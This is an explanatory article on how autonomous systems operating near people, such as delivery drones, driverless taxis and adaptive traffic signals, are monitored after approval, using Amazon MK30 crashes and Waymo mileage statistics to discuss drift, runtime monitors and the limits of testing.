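# Monitoring autonomous systems that operate near people

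## Autonomous systems near people and how they are watched

An autonomous system is a machine or controller that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person approving each action. Many work behind fences, in warehouses or mines, where the people at risk are mostly trained staff. Delivery drones, driverless taxis and adaptive traffic signals work in public, among people who did not agree to take part and usually cannot opt out. Monitoring means checking that a system in service remains as safe as it was when it was approved, and acting in time when it does not. The operator, the organisation that runs the system and answers for it, is mainly responsible for monitoring, and in some places the law requires it.

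### Three systems and the people around them

Amazon's MK30 is a typical delivery drone. It weighs about 78 pounds (35 kg) and carries up to 5 pounds, according to *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a technical report by the environmental consultancy ESA. The drone takes off vertically, switches to winged flight and follows a predefined route at about 200 feet and 67 miles per hour. It stops over the customer's yard, descends to 13 feet, opens a pair of doors and drops the package. It aborts the delivery if it detects a person, animal or object within 5 metres of the drop point.

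A serious failure could drop all of that weight on whoever is below, along with six spinning propellers and a lithium-ion battery that can catch fire. The customer accepted some risk by placing an order, but the neighbours and the people under the route did not. They also put up with lesser disturbances every day. In College Station, Texas, where Amazon has since stopped flying, residents called the MK30 "incessant" and an "invasion of our personal space", according to Flying magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

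Nobody steers Amazon's delivery drones from moment to moment. Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* reports that remote pilots oversee the drones, which rely mostly on on-board equipment to detect and avoid obstacles. One remote supervisor may watch many aircraft. Amazon's plan for an older model, the MK27-2, limited each pilot to 20 drones, according to a 2022 Federal Register notice. The supervisor may also be far away. A UPS subsidiary asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let pilots in Kentucky conduct flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio.

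A driverless taxi carries paying passengers with nobody in the driving seat. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser light) detect what is on the road, and software predicts how everyone nearby will move and chooses a path and speed many times a second. Waymo, an Alphabet company, is the best-known operator in the United States, and Baidu runs a large service in China. The car weighs around two tonnes and shares the street with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. It can hit them or harm them less directly, for instance by blocking an ambulance. When the software cannot handle a situation, people elsewhere may respond to requests for guidance from the car, an arrangement known as remote assistance.

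An adaptive traffic signal controller detects approaching vehicles with wire loops under the road, cameras or radar, and lengthens or shortens each green phase to suit, often in coordination with neighbouring junctions. A city or regional transport department normally runs it, using a supplier's software. The controller has no physical contact with people, so its mistakes affect them through how other people move. For example, a crossing phase may end before a slow walker reaches the kerb, or a queue may back up through the next junction. Everyone who uses the junction is subject to the controller's timing, but few of them know that it varies.

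Some engineers would not call the signal autonomous. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, distinguishes automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems. Automatic systems react to inputs as programmed, adaptive systems adjust themselves through feedback, and autonomous systems choose between courses of action by their own priorities and goals. By these definitions, most signal controllers are adaptive. The broader definition of "autonomous" is more useful for monitoring, because even with an adaptive signal, no person looks at each decision before it affects the pedestrian.

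### The conditions and the argument behind an approval

Before an autonomous system enters service, its maker or operator states the conditions in which it should work, including places, weather, speeds and traffic. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. A driverless taxi's domain might cover the mapped streets of one city, day and night, but not in snow. Amazon did not seek certification for its MK27-2 delivery drone to fly into known icing.

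The statement is useful only if it is specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for machines that act in the physical world, warns against labels as broad as "indoor operation" because they omit variables that directly change the risk, such as payload, how close people come and the state of the communication link. Even a careful list can miss a variable. *Flying* magazine reports that Prime Air, Amazon's drone business, discovered only after flying in the Arizona desert that dust was interfering with its altitude sensors. A drone could be inside its permitted area in fair weather and still encounter dust that interfered with its sensors.

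The operational design domain feeds into a second document, the safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (Much of the literature prefers the broader term "assurance case".) The top-level claim might be that a given drone model, running a given software version, can deliver within 7.5 miles of a given depot without exceeding a stated risk to people on the ground. Narrower claims about navigation, the motors, or what happens when the radio link drops support the top-level claim, and test results and analyses support the narrower claims, with assumptions at every level.

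Monitoring starts with the assumptions in the safety case. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robotics and autonomous systems, advises developers to identify each assumption that must hold for the system to be safe but could stop holding in service. For example, if the safety case assumes that a visual sensor has a minimum level of light, the light level has to be measured during operation.

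Assurance before deployment builds the safety argument and tests it through simulation, closed-site trials and code analysis, while monitoring in operation checks whether the argument's assumptions hold where the system is running now. The 2021 white paper calls the difference between those assumptions and actual conditions the "reality gap", and recommends checks during operation to complement the earlier ones. The gap can also widen after launch if a supplier updates the software, a technician replaces a sensor, or people change how they behave around the machine. Performance may then decline gradually, which engineers call drift. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore treats approval as one stage in a loop: validate, deploy, monitor, diagnose, restrict or update, and validate again.

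### The five parts of a monitoring arrangement

A monitoring arrangement has to specify more than the quantity being monitored. For each monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for five things: the assumption, the signal that tests it, the threshold at which the assumption no longer counts as true, the response with its deadline, and the authority that confirms or resolves the event. The example below applies these to a drone's height above ground during a delivery. Amazon has declined to describe how its altitude system works, so the sensor pairing and threshold are invented. The descent figures come from ESA.

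1. *The assumption.* The height that the software uses is close to the true height. The drone depends on this to stop at 13 feet and not at head height.
2. *The signal.* Two instruments that work on different principles, say a lidar pointing at the ground and a pressure sensor, each give a height ten times a second, and a separate program compares them. Such a program, running alongside the main system and reporting when a stated condition breaks, is a runtime monitor.
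3. *The threshold.* The two heights differ by more than 3 feet for half a second. Without the half-second, one stray reading would end a delivery for no reason, which is a false alarm. A longer wait would cut the false alarms further and use up time that the response needs.
4. *The response and its deadline.* The drone stops descending and climbs. It comes down from 140 feet to 13 in 27 seconds, or about 4.7 feet per second, so a drone that failed to stop at 13 feet would reach the ground in under three seconds. Half a second has gone on confirming the alarm. The climb has to begin within the two seconds or so that remain.
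5. *The authority.* Software on the drone must act alone, because a remote supervisor with several aircraft on the screen could not notice the alarm, understand it and respond in two seconds. The supervisor decides what comes next, such as whether the drone flies home. Whether the rest of the fleet keeps flying is a decision for the operator's safety staff.

Two crashes in December 2024 show how much depends on the second part. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, describes two MK30 drones at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, that cut power to their propellers in mid-air, one at 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, at 183 feet. Faulty lidar readings had led the software to treat the drones as on the ground. Switching off the motors is the right response to a landing, but in the air it left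 less than four seconds before impact (a free-fall calculation that ignores air resistance), and no later check could have helped.

The previous model had two metal prongs underneath that pushed in on touchdown, and one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the drone's software accepted a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed. The MK30 has no prongs. Amazon called the reporting misleading, said that it had found ways to replicate the missing sensors, and maintained that the new drone is safer than the old one. The immediate cause is less disputed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, attributed the loss of power to an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the copy of its finding in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg adds that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in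 rain.

The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), an environmental review, describes the MK30 drone as having "redundancy for critical systems". That description is too general for monitoring, which requires a written record of which instrument checks which, and whether rain, dust or one bad update could make both give false readings at once.

The fourth part can also fail, even when the alarm is correct. In February 2025 Amazon tested a contingency landing by flying a second drone over an MK30 that was climbing away from a delivery. The MK30 detected the second drone and descended, as intended. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), it then struck a cart that the testers had placed in the delivery area, made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and fell to the ground.

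### From fractions of a second to months

Where a check has to run depends on the deadline in the fourth part. Aviation has the longest experience with this. *In-Time Safety Assurance Systems for Emerging Autonomous Flight Operations*, a NASA paper by Young, Quach and colleagues (2018), describes airline safety as two loops that run at the same time. Each loop involves identifying, assessing and reducing hazards. The operational loop takes from seconds to a few days and relies mostly on pilots and controllers responding to warnings. The design loop takes from months to decades and involves changing the equipment, procedures or training.

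The design loop and the operational loop feed each other. Collision warning for airliners spent years in the design loop while it was developed and installed. Once in the cockpit, it became part of the operational loop, where the pilot manoeuvres a few seconds after a warning. The NASA team asked whether the analysis of pooled flight data, which normally belongs to the design loop, could be done in seconds to days. They offered a preliminary design but no test results, and cautioned that rushing the design loop risks missing an unintended consequence that makes things worse.

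It helps to divide the range more finely for drones, taxis and signals. Onboard checks run many times a second and act without human approval. Examples include the 5-metre rule at the drop point and the comparison of heights.

Control-room monitoring works on a timescale of minutes. Young and colleagues imagine a drone carrying medical specimens three miles across a city. Before take-off, a risk service scores the direct route as dangerous because of a lunchtime crowd, a school and a baseball game, so the operator plans a longer one. Halfway along, headwinds drain the battery, and another service proposes a shortcut over the stadium, which has emptied early. The drone's own sensors could not have provided most of this information.

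On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, without injuring anyone. The times given here come from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an entry on an independent site that republishes the investigator's records. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. They finished the morning scan at about 6:58 and found no obstacles. Between 7:30 and 8:00, a crew put up a mobile crane that reached about 197 feet, close to the drones' planned flight height of 200 feet. The first drone struck it at 9:49. The second left the depot at 9:56 and hit the crane at 9:58. Someone with the authority to ground the second drone would have had time to do so if they had learned of the first collision, but the published facts do not establish what Amazon's staff knew in the seven minutes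 before it took off.

Fleet data can reveal trends over weeks. One drone that aborts one delivery in fifty is no cause for concern. But if the share across ten thousand deliveries rises from one in fifty to one in thirty, aborted deliveries increase from 200 to about 333, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Frequent, minor events like these are leading indicators, meaning analysts expect their rate to change before the injury rate does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests counting repeated replanning, safety filter activations and human interventions, any of which can reveal a shrinking safety margin while every trip still ends well.

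Regulators and accident investigators usually need months. The FAA approved Amazon's changes to altitude sensing on 12 March 2025, twelve weeks after the December crashes. The NTSB published its findings on the February test crash after eleven weeks, even though the inquiry was short and nobody travelled to the scene.

A check can prevent the first harm only if it is faster than the failure. On-board monitors are therefore the only defence against sudden dangers involving a single machine, such as a wrong height or a child stepping out, but they catch only conditions that someone specified in advance. They also miss faults when the system and its monitor rely on the same bad reading. A control room can catch problems that build over minutes, as well as problems that have already affected one vehicle and could affect others.

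Fleet analysis reveals deterioration too slight to show up in any one vehicle, but it needs many events first, so it protects later bystanders better than early ones. Regulators act slowly, but they can compare operators and order design changes. They can also catch faults that an operator may overlook in its own monitoring, such as scanning for obstacles only twice a day in a district where a crane can go up in half an hour.

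## What counts as drift

Drift is a change over time in an autonomous system, its surroundings or the people around it that makes the system perform worse than the level its regulator or operator approved. That level comes from the safety case, which states a tolerable risk per flight, per mile or per signal cycle. Because the risk is a rate, growth alone does not count as drift. If a drone service doubles its flights and its aborted deliveries also double, the service has not drifted. The definition includes sudden decline as well as slow decline, because one software update can worsen performance as much in a second as wear does in three years. Many engineers use the word only for slow decline.

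### The terms that can change

A short formula separates the sources of drift. Let $x$ be what the sensors report, $y$ the correct response, and $f$ the software that turns $x$ into an action. $L$ is the harm that follows when the software does $f(x)$ and the correct response was $y$. The expected harm of one decision at time $t$ is then

$$R_t = \sum_x \sum_y P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)\,L_t(f_t(x), y)$$

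Here $P_t(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$, and $P_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the correct response to it. Whoever approves the system accepts $R_0$, the expected harm on the first day of service. Drift means that $R_t$ has risen above $R_0$, and any of the four terms with a subscript $t$ can raise $R_t$.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The system meets a different mix of situations, but the correct response to each is unchanged. In an invented example, a drone misjudges its height once per million deliveries in clean air and 100 times per million in dust. If 1% of deliveries meet dust, the overall rate is about 2 per million. If that share rises to 20%, the rate rises to about 21 per million, even though the drone and its software are the same. A shift toward clean air would make the service safer,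 so a change in inputs is a reason to look for drift but doesn't prove it.

In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input calls for a different response. At 3.5 feet per second, a walking speed that American traffic engineers commonly assume, a pedestrian needs 12 seconds to cross a 42-foot road. If a care home opens nearby and the typical walking speed falls to 2.8 feet per second, the crossing signal should allow 15 seconds, even though its controller receives the same button press as before.

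Software can detect covariate shift by comparing this month's inputs with last year's, without knowing any correct answers. Concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so someone has to look at outcomes, for instance by counting the people still in the road when the lights change. Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift also depends on what the system measures. If a camera estimated walking speed, the care home would show up in the inputs as more slow walkers, and the concept shift would become a covariate shift.

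A software update changes $f$ on every machine that installs it, usually within days. It is the easiest source of drift to investigate because it has an exact date and a previous version. Engineers can run old recordings through both versions and list every case where the two act differently. The average can be misleading, because an update that prevents many needless aborts may lower expected harm overall but raise it in rain.

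Hardware wear can enter the formula in several places. A scratched lens changes the inputs. A height sensor that has come to read two feet too high produces concept shift, because a reading of 13 feet now means 11. Worn brakes change $L$ by making the same software decision more harmful. A change in the surroundings can also change $L$. If a playground opens under a drone route, the drone is no more likely to fall, but a fall is more likely to hit a child.

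People also change their behaviour in response to the machine. Pedestrians who learn that driverless taxis always yield may step out in front of them more often, so the taxis' yielding changes the system's inputs. Remote supervisors who have dismissed fifty false alarms may be slower to act on the next one. Safety researchers studied this kind of change long before driverless taxis existed.

### How working practice moves

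Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave the best-known account of drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He wanted to explain disasters such as the 1987 capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge, in which many people's ordinary decisions combined to create a risk that nobody had chosen. He pictured work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

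People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But two pressures push these variations toward the boundary of safe operation. Management seeks efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff avoid overload by looking for the way of working that takes the least effort. Staff feel a tight budget or a hard shift every day, but they may get no sign of the safety boundary until they cross it.

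Layers of protection make the boundary harder to see. If a drone operator has ground scans, on-board obstacle detection and remote supervisors, a crew that skips one scan will almost always avoid an accident because the other layers still work. Meanwhile, each supervisor may have taken on more aircraft, trusting the scans. Each group's safety margin depends on which precautions the others have relaxed, and no group can see all of these changes. Rasmussen doubted that the effects of campaigns for stricter compliance would last, since the two pressures continue after a campaign ends. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people how to cope near it.

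In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, studied an accident on 14 April 1994 in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. He called the underlying process practical drift, in which local practice slowly departs from written procedure.

In his account, planners write strict rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends on every other. Day to day, the units seldom meet and the rules seem stricter than the work requires, so each unit adjusts them to its own task. The adjustments are sensible and nothing goes wrong, in this case for about three years. Then an unusual day brings the units together, and each acts on the belief that the others still follow the original rules. The written order kept aircraft out of the zone until fighters had searched it, but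 Army helicopters had come to enter earlier routinely, while the fighter pilots believed that they were the first to arrive.

Rasmussen's account depends on pressure and Snook's does not, so they suggest different checks. An operator would detect the migration Rasmussen describes by tracking quantities that approach a limit, such as aircraft per supervisor, and the drift Snook describes by comparing what each team does with what the other teams assume it does. Both accounts rely heavily on accidents, which is a weakness. An investigator working backward from an accident will nearly always find some departure from procedure, but many organisations depart from procedure for decades without an accident. A gap between practice and procedure is therefore better evidence that the safety case is out of date than that an accident is coming.

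### Changes that are not drift

A sudden fault in one machine is usually not drift. The approved risk for a drone fleet already allows for some motors to burn out, so a fleet whose motors burn out at the expected rate is performing as approved. If motors across the fleet start to fail twice as often, that is drift. An operator can rarely tell from a single failure whether the rate has changed.

A defect can also be present from the first day and come to light later. Amazon found that Arizona dust was disturbing the MK30's altitude readings. In a 2025 post about its testing, the company wrote that it had expected more dust around Phoenix and had designed for it, and that the interference had never caused a safety problem in flight. The MK30 had served Phoenix since its commercial launch in November 2024, so unless the air grew dustier, the risk was the same in January as on the first day,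 and only Amazon's knowledge of it had changed. A machine-learning engineer could still correctly call this covariate shift, with the test data as the baseline.

The remedy depends on whether a fault is drift or an original defect. An operator can often undo drift by restoring an earlier software version or replacing a part. An original defect leaves no earlier good state to restore, and every past trip carried the risk. Replaying old recordings helps to tell the two apart, because an original defect will show up in the oldest ones too. Complaints alone are not enough, since they could reflect either worse driving or closer watching. This applies to the reports that, according to the NTSB, Austin's school district has made since the start of the 2025/26 school year about Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

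An attack can resemble covariate shift in the data. Someone who shines a laser at a lidar or broadcasts false satellite positions gives the system unfamiliar inputs. But unlike a natural cause such as dust, an attacker looks for weak points in the monitor, so past frequencies are a poor guide to what comes next. The operator also needs to secure the system and preserve evidence, not only correct its performance.

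### Pendleton: a change in the software

Two MK30 drones lost power four minutes apart over Amazon's Pendleton test range on 16 December 2024. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the NTSB traced the false touchdown readings to a new software installation. The installation abruptly changed $f$ in the formula, so at first sight the case fits the definition of drift.

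Reports differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg's story, which Claims Journal reprinted, says the drones were in light rain and cites NTSB documents for its account of the lidar errors. Flying reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The copy of the record in RecallCheck does not resolve this, because it lists the weather as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), a category based on visibility and distance from cloud that can include light rain. The one-sentence probable cause names the update and does not mention rain.

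The answer would affect who was at risk. If the fault occurred only in rain, drones with the same software in the Arizona desert were in little danger on most days, and a ban on flying in rain would have contained the problem. If it could also occur in dry air, any drone with the update could have lost power anywhere.

The separate dispute over the missing landing switches is about whether one wrong reading should have been enough to stop the motors. Bloomberg's source said the older MK27 used a two-out-of-three rule. If that description is correct, two unpressed switches would have contradicted a lidar that wrongly reported the ground at 217 feet, and the motors would have kept running. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. Its spokesperson said the company now uses multiple sensor inputs, so an errant lidar reading can no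 longer cause an accident.

Nobody has established why Amazon removed the switches. Bloomberg notes that engineers often cut parts they consider redundant, to save money and weight, which resembles Rasmussen's account of protections eroding under pressure. Another explanation, from one source, is that Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' yards, while the MK30 drops packages from the air. That change may have removed one reason for the switches, although the MK30 still has to land at its depot.

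It is less certain whether the delivery service itself drifted. Flying describes the flights as tests of a software upgrade, and the RecallCheck copy lists them under Part 91, the general US flight rules, whereas Amazon's deliveries fly under Part 135, the rules for commercial carriers. If the update never reached a delivery drone, the tests caught the problem before it reached the public. An Amazon spokesperson defended the tests on those grounds in Flying's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, saying the company expects such incidents when it pushes aircraft past their limits. But Amazon kept delivering until 17 January, 32 days after the crashes, and told GeekWire that the crashes were not the primary reason for the pause that followed. None of these accounts says which software the delivery drones were running in those 32 days.

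A simple plausibility check might have rejected the false touchdown before the first crash. At the normal delivery descent speed of 4.7 feet per second, a drone needs 46 seconds to come down from 217 feet, so it cannot be on the ground a moment later. After the crash, the stopped motors and the last known height of 217 feet would together have been enough to trigger an automatic alarm covering every drone with the same software.

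Four minutes is ample time to send such an alarm, but choosing the response is harder. Ordering the second drone to hover would have left it exposed to the same false reading. It would have been better to disable the automatic motor cut-off until a person confirmed the landing, but that works only if engineers have already built a command for it. Without that command, the operator could have brought the drone down immediately over the test range's empty ground, though there may be no such space in a suburb.

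### Tolleson: a change in the surroundings

The two collisions with the Tolleson crane in October 2025 look like the opposite case. The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause. The text of the NTSB Reports (2025) entry on the first drone matches the narrative in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025), posted three weeks after the event, so the later version added nothing of substance.

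The crane, the largest hazard of the morning, had arrived at the building site at 5:30, two hours before its crew began to raise it. It was still folded down while Amazon's ground crews were doing their scan, so a crew looking for tall objects could miss it. They would probably have learned of it by asking building sites what they planned to raise that day.

Under the formula, the kind of drift that morning depends on which component $f$ stands for. Amazon's planning software builds a model of the area and draws routes around known obstacles. Its inputs were the same at 9:00 as at 7:00, but the correct route had changed, which is concept shift. For the drone's sensors, the crane was a new object in view, so the inputs had changed. Amazon had prepared for this by erecting a crane in a drone's flight path, according to its post on testing. The factual reports do not explain why the on-board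 sensors failed to prevent either collision.

The system may also have been at fault. According to their own data, the drones were just above the top of the boom, but the crane operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet, which is 35 to 50 feet lower. The operator was judging by eye from the ground, so his estimate is more likely to be wrong than the drones' data, but Amazon's history of altitude errors makes a fault in the data worth ruling out.

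The second drone's last four seconds add little evidence of drift. According to NTSB Reports, it dropped 145 feet in that time, or about 36 feet per second. That is nearly eight times its normal rate of descent and looks like a fall after impact, although Flying notes that the drone may have dropped before the impact.

The world changed that morning and the drones apparently did not, but this may not hold over the life of the service. Construction crews raise cranes in growing suburbs on ordinary working days, and presumably did so when Amazon began flying from Tolleson in November 2024. If cranes were no more common in October 2025, the risk had not risen. The safety argument had always relied on the weak assumption that two scans a day were enough. A crane that goes up just after a 7:00 scan can stand for about five hours before the midday scan. Snook's practical drift does not fit either,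 because the crew did the morning scan as required and the procedure itself was at fault.

A monitor outside the second drone could have saved it. There were seven minutes to act before take-off and another 99 seconds of flight before the drone began its final drop. A rule that suspends launches along a route whenever a drone there loses radio contact in flight would have been enough. The rule would produce false alarms, since a radio can drop out for harmless reasons, but each would only delay a parcel.

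In the first minutes after a crash, an operator cannot know whether the cause was a software fault, as at Pendleton, or an obstacle, as at Tolleson. A software fault can affect any drone running the same version, however far away, while an obstacle threatens any drone on the same route, whatever its version. The cautious response is to stop both groups and release each as the evidence comes in.

Amazon treated the Tolleson crashes as the result of a change in the surroundings. Shepardson (2025) reports in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that the company stopped Arizona deliveries on the Thursday and planned to resume on the Friday. Amazon said the drones were not at fault and that it would add visual inspections for cranes. More inspections shorten the time a crane can stand unnoticed, but they don't stop another drone from launching after one disappears,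 which is the weakness the second collision exposed. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem".

Two more collisions with overhead lines have followed. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery in Waco, Texas, according to Flying. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that an Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit a year later. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

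These events could mean that the drones are getting worse at avoiding thin obstacles, or that Amazon is flying more of them in more places at the same risk per flight. Telling which is true requires the number of flights. *Flying* magazine noted in November 2025 that Amazon had not published a delivery total since passing 100 deliveries in 2023.

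## Why testing and design cannot remove all the risk

A plausibility check might have prevented the Pendleton crashes, and asking building sites about their plans might have prevented those at Tolleson. It is tempting to conclude that enough testing and careful design would make monitoring unnecessary. The argument against that conclusion has four premises:

1. The worst harms are too rare to measure before deployment.
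2. Nobody can list every situation that will arise in an open environment.
3. Written requirements leave out things that people care about.
4. The system, its surroundings and its users change after approval.

If these four claims are true, some of the risk can be discovered only in operation. Each is open to objections, and the first is much weaker for minor injuries than for deaths.

### Deaths are too rare to measure in tests

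Suppose that a driverless car has the same small probability $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, and that one mile doesn't affect the next. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has just driven $n$ such miles wants to know the highest value of $p$ that is still believable. By convention, this is the value at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

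$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3 in $n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Autonomous cars are usually compared with human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency, puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, the latest figure for a full year. An autonomous car would have to drive about 273 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the national one.

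In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The required distance grows if deaths occur. Estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

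Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software that must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the road benchmark of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in 3.6 million hours. That is about 275 times less demanding, but a test fleet still cannot drive enough hours to demonstrate it.

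Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if the only evidence of a system's reliability is that it has run for some period without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

Driverless fleets have covered distances that looked impossible in 2016, but in commercial service rather than in tests. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from about 170.7 million at the end of 2025. That total is within 1% of the 273 million miles needed under the rule of three, but the rule applies only if nobody died over that distance.

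Two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the end of June, and a third died in Dallas in August. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that in the first two, human drivers rear-ended an empty Waymo. In Dallas, an SUV hit a man who had entered the road, and he then struck a Waymo. Waymo told reporters that its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 miles per hour, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*.

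Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, below the national rate of 1.10. But with only two deaths, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million, so the data are consistent with a death rate half the national one or twice it. Leaving out deaths in which Waymo was not at fault would reduce the count to zero and the bound to 1.1, but a fair comparison would also leave out such deaths for human drivers, which would lower the benchmark. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

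The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes rural roads and motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. The national rate counts each death once against the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas the calculation above attributes a multi-vehicle crash entirely to Waymo. The 271.3 million miles also cover every software version that Waymo has used, which the company pools because splitting the data by version would weaken the statistics. If each update can change the risk, the relevant record for the current version is much shorter than the total.

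Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard objected to using deaths as the measure. Bishop (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone, so the number of crashes may matter more. Crashes are common enough that about a million miles without one would be sufficient, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each.

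He was largely right about the less serious harms. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the areas where it operates. Independent researchers found a smaller but still large difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police and put Waymo's rate 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The data ran to the end of 2024 and covered about 50 million driverless miles, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a summary by IIHS, the insurers' research institute that employs the researchers.

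Crash counts can substitute for death counts only if a machine's crashes are fatal about as often as a human driver's, and they may not be. Airbags don't protect pedestrians, and a machine can fail in ways that people rarely do. For example, a driverless car from Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged the person, which probably worsened the injuries but would not raise the crash count.

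The public cannot calculate accident rates for most other operators. Teoh and colleagues note that other driverless-car companies publish few or no mileage figures, and that no national rule requires them to do so. Amazon's delivery totals are also missing, so the public cannot calculate a rate for its drones either.

Adding a second kind of sensor is usually good engineering, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple kinds of sensor "indispensable". If each of two height sensors gives a false reading once in 10,000 deliveries, engineers can calculate that both will be wrong together once in 100 million, without observing that many deliveries. This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently.

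But this calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. If just 1% of one sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy rain or a bad update, the joint failure rate is about one in a million, a hundred times higher than calculated. To find out whether the shared fraction is 1% or 0.01%, the engineer has to observe joint failures, the rare events the engineer hoped to avoid measuring. Butler and Finelli made this point about independently written versions of the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested 27 such versions on a million inputs in 1986 and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

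### Nobody can list every situation

Tests can cover only the situations that someone thought to include. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) tested a drone that surveys a simulated mine. Their description of the mine covers dust, light, airflow, methane, machinery and wall materials. These allow thousands of combinations, and they call the full space of situations limitless. Their initial test grid has $2^5 = 32$ situations, defined by five yes-or-no questions: whether the drone must turn a corner, whether an obstacle is in the way, whether the route passes near a wall, whether it is dark, and whether a person is present.

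The tests caught failures. In total darkness, the drone followed its route for a while and then hit a bar. When the researchers delayed its detection of people by three seconds, the test software correctly reported that the drone had failed to slow down. But each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of situations to test, and thirty questions give more than a billion. Testing every situation in a grid also cannot show how a system behaves in conditions the grid leaves out. The five questions don't cover dust, for example, which caused Amazon's sensor trouble in Arizona.

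Defenders of simulation reply that testers don't need to run every combination of conditions, because most are harmless and testers can run the dangerous ones more often. If 1% of deliveries encounter dust, a tester can run half the simulated deliveries in dust and count each failure there as one-fiftieth of a failure. On average, this gives the same estimate from far fewer runs. Proma, Hodge and Alexander write in *Situation Coverage Based Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Aerial Drone* that methods of this kind can greatly reduce real-world testing. The methods still depend on knowing how often dust occurs in the real world and whether the simulated sensor reacts to it as the real one does.

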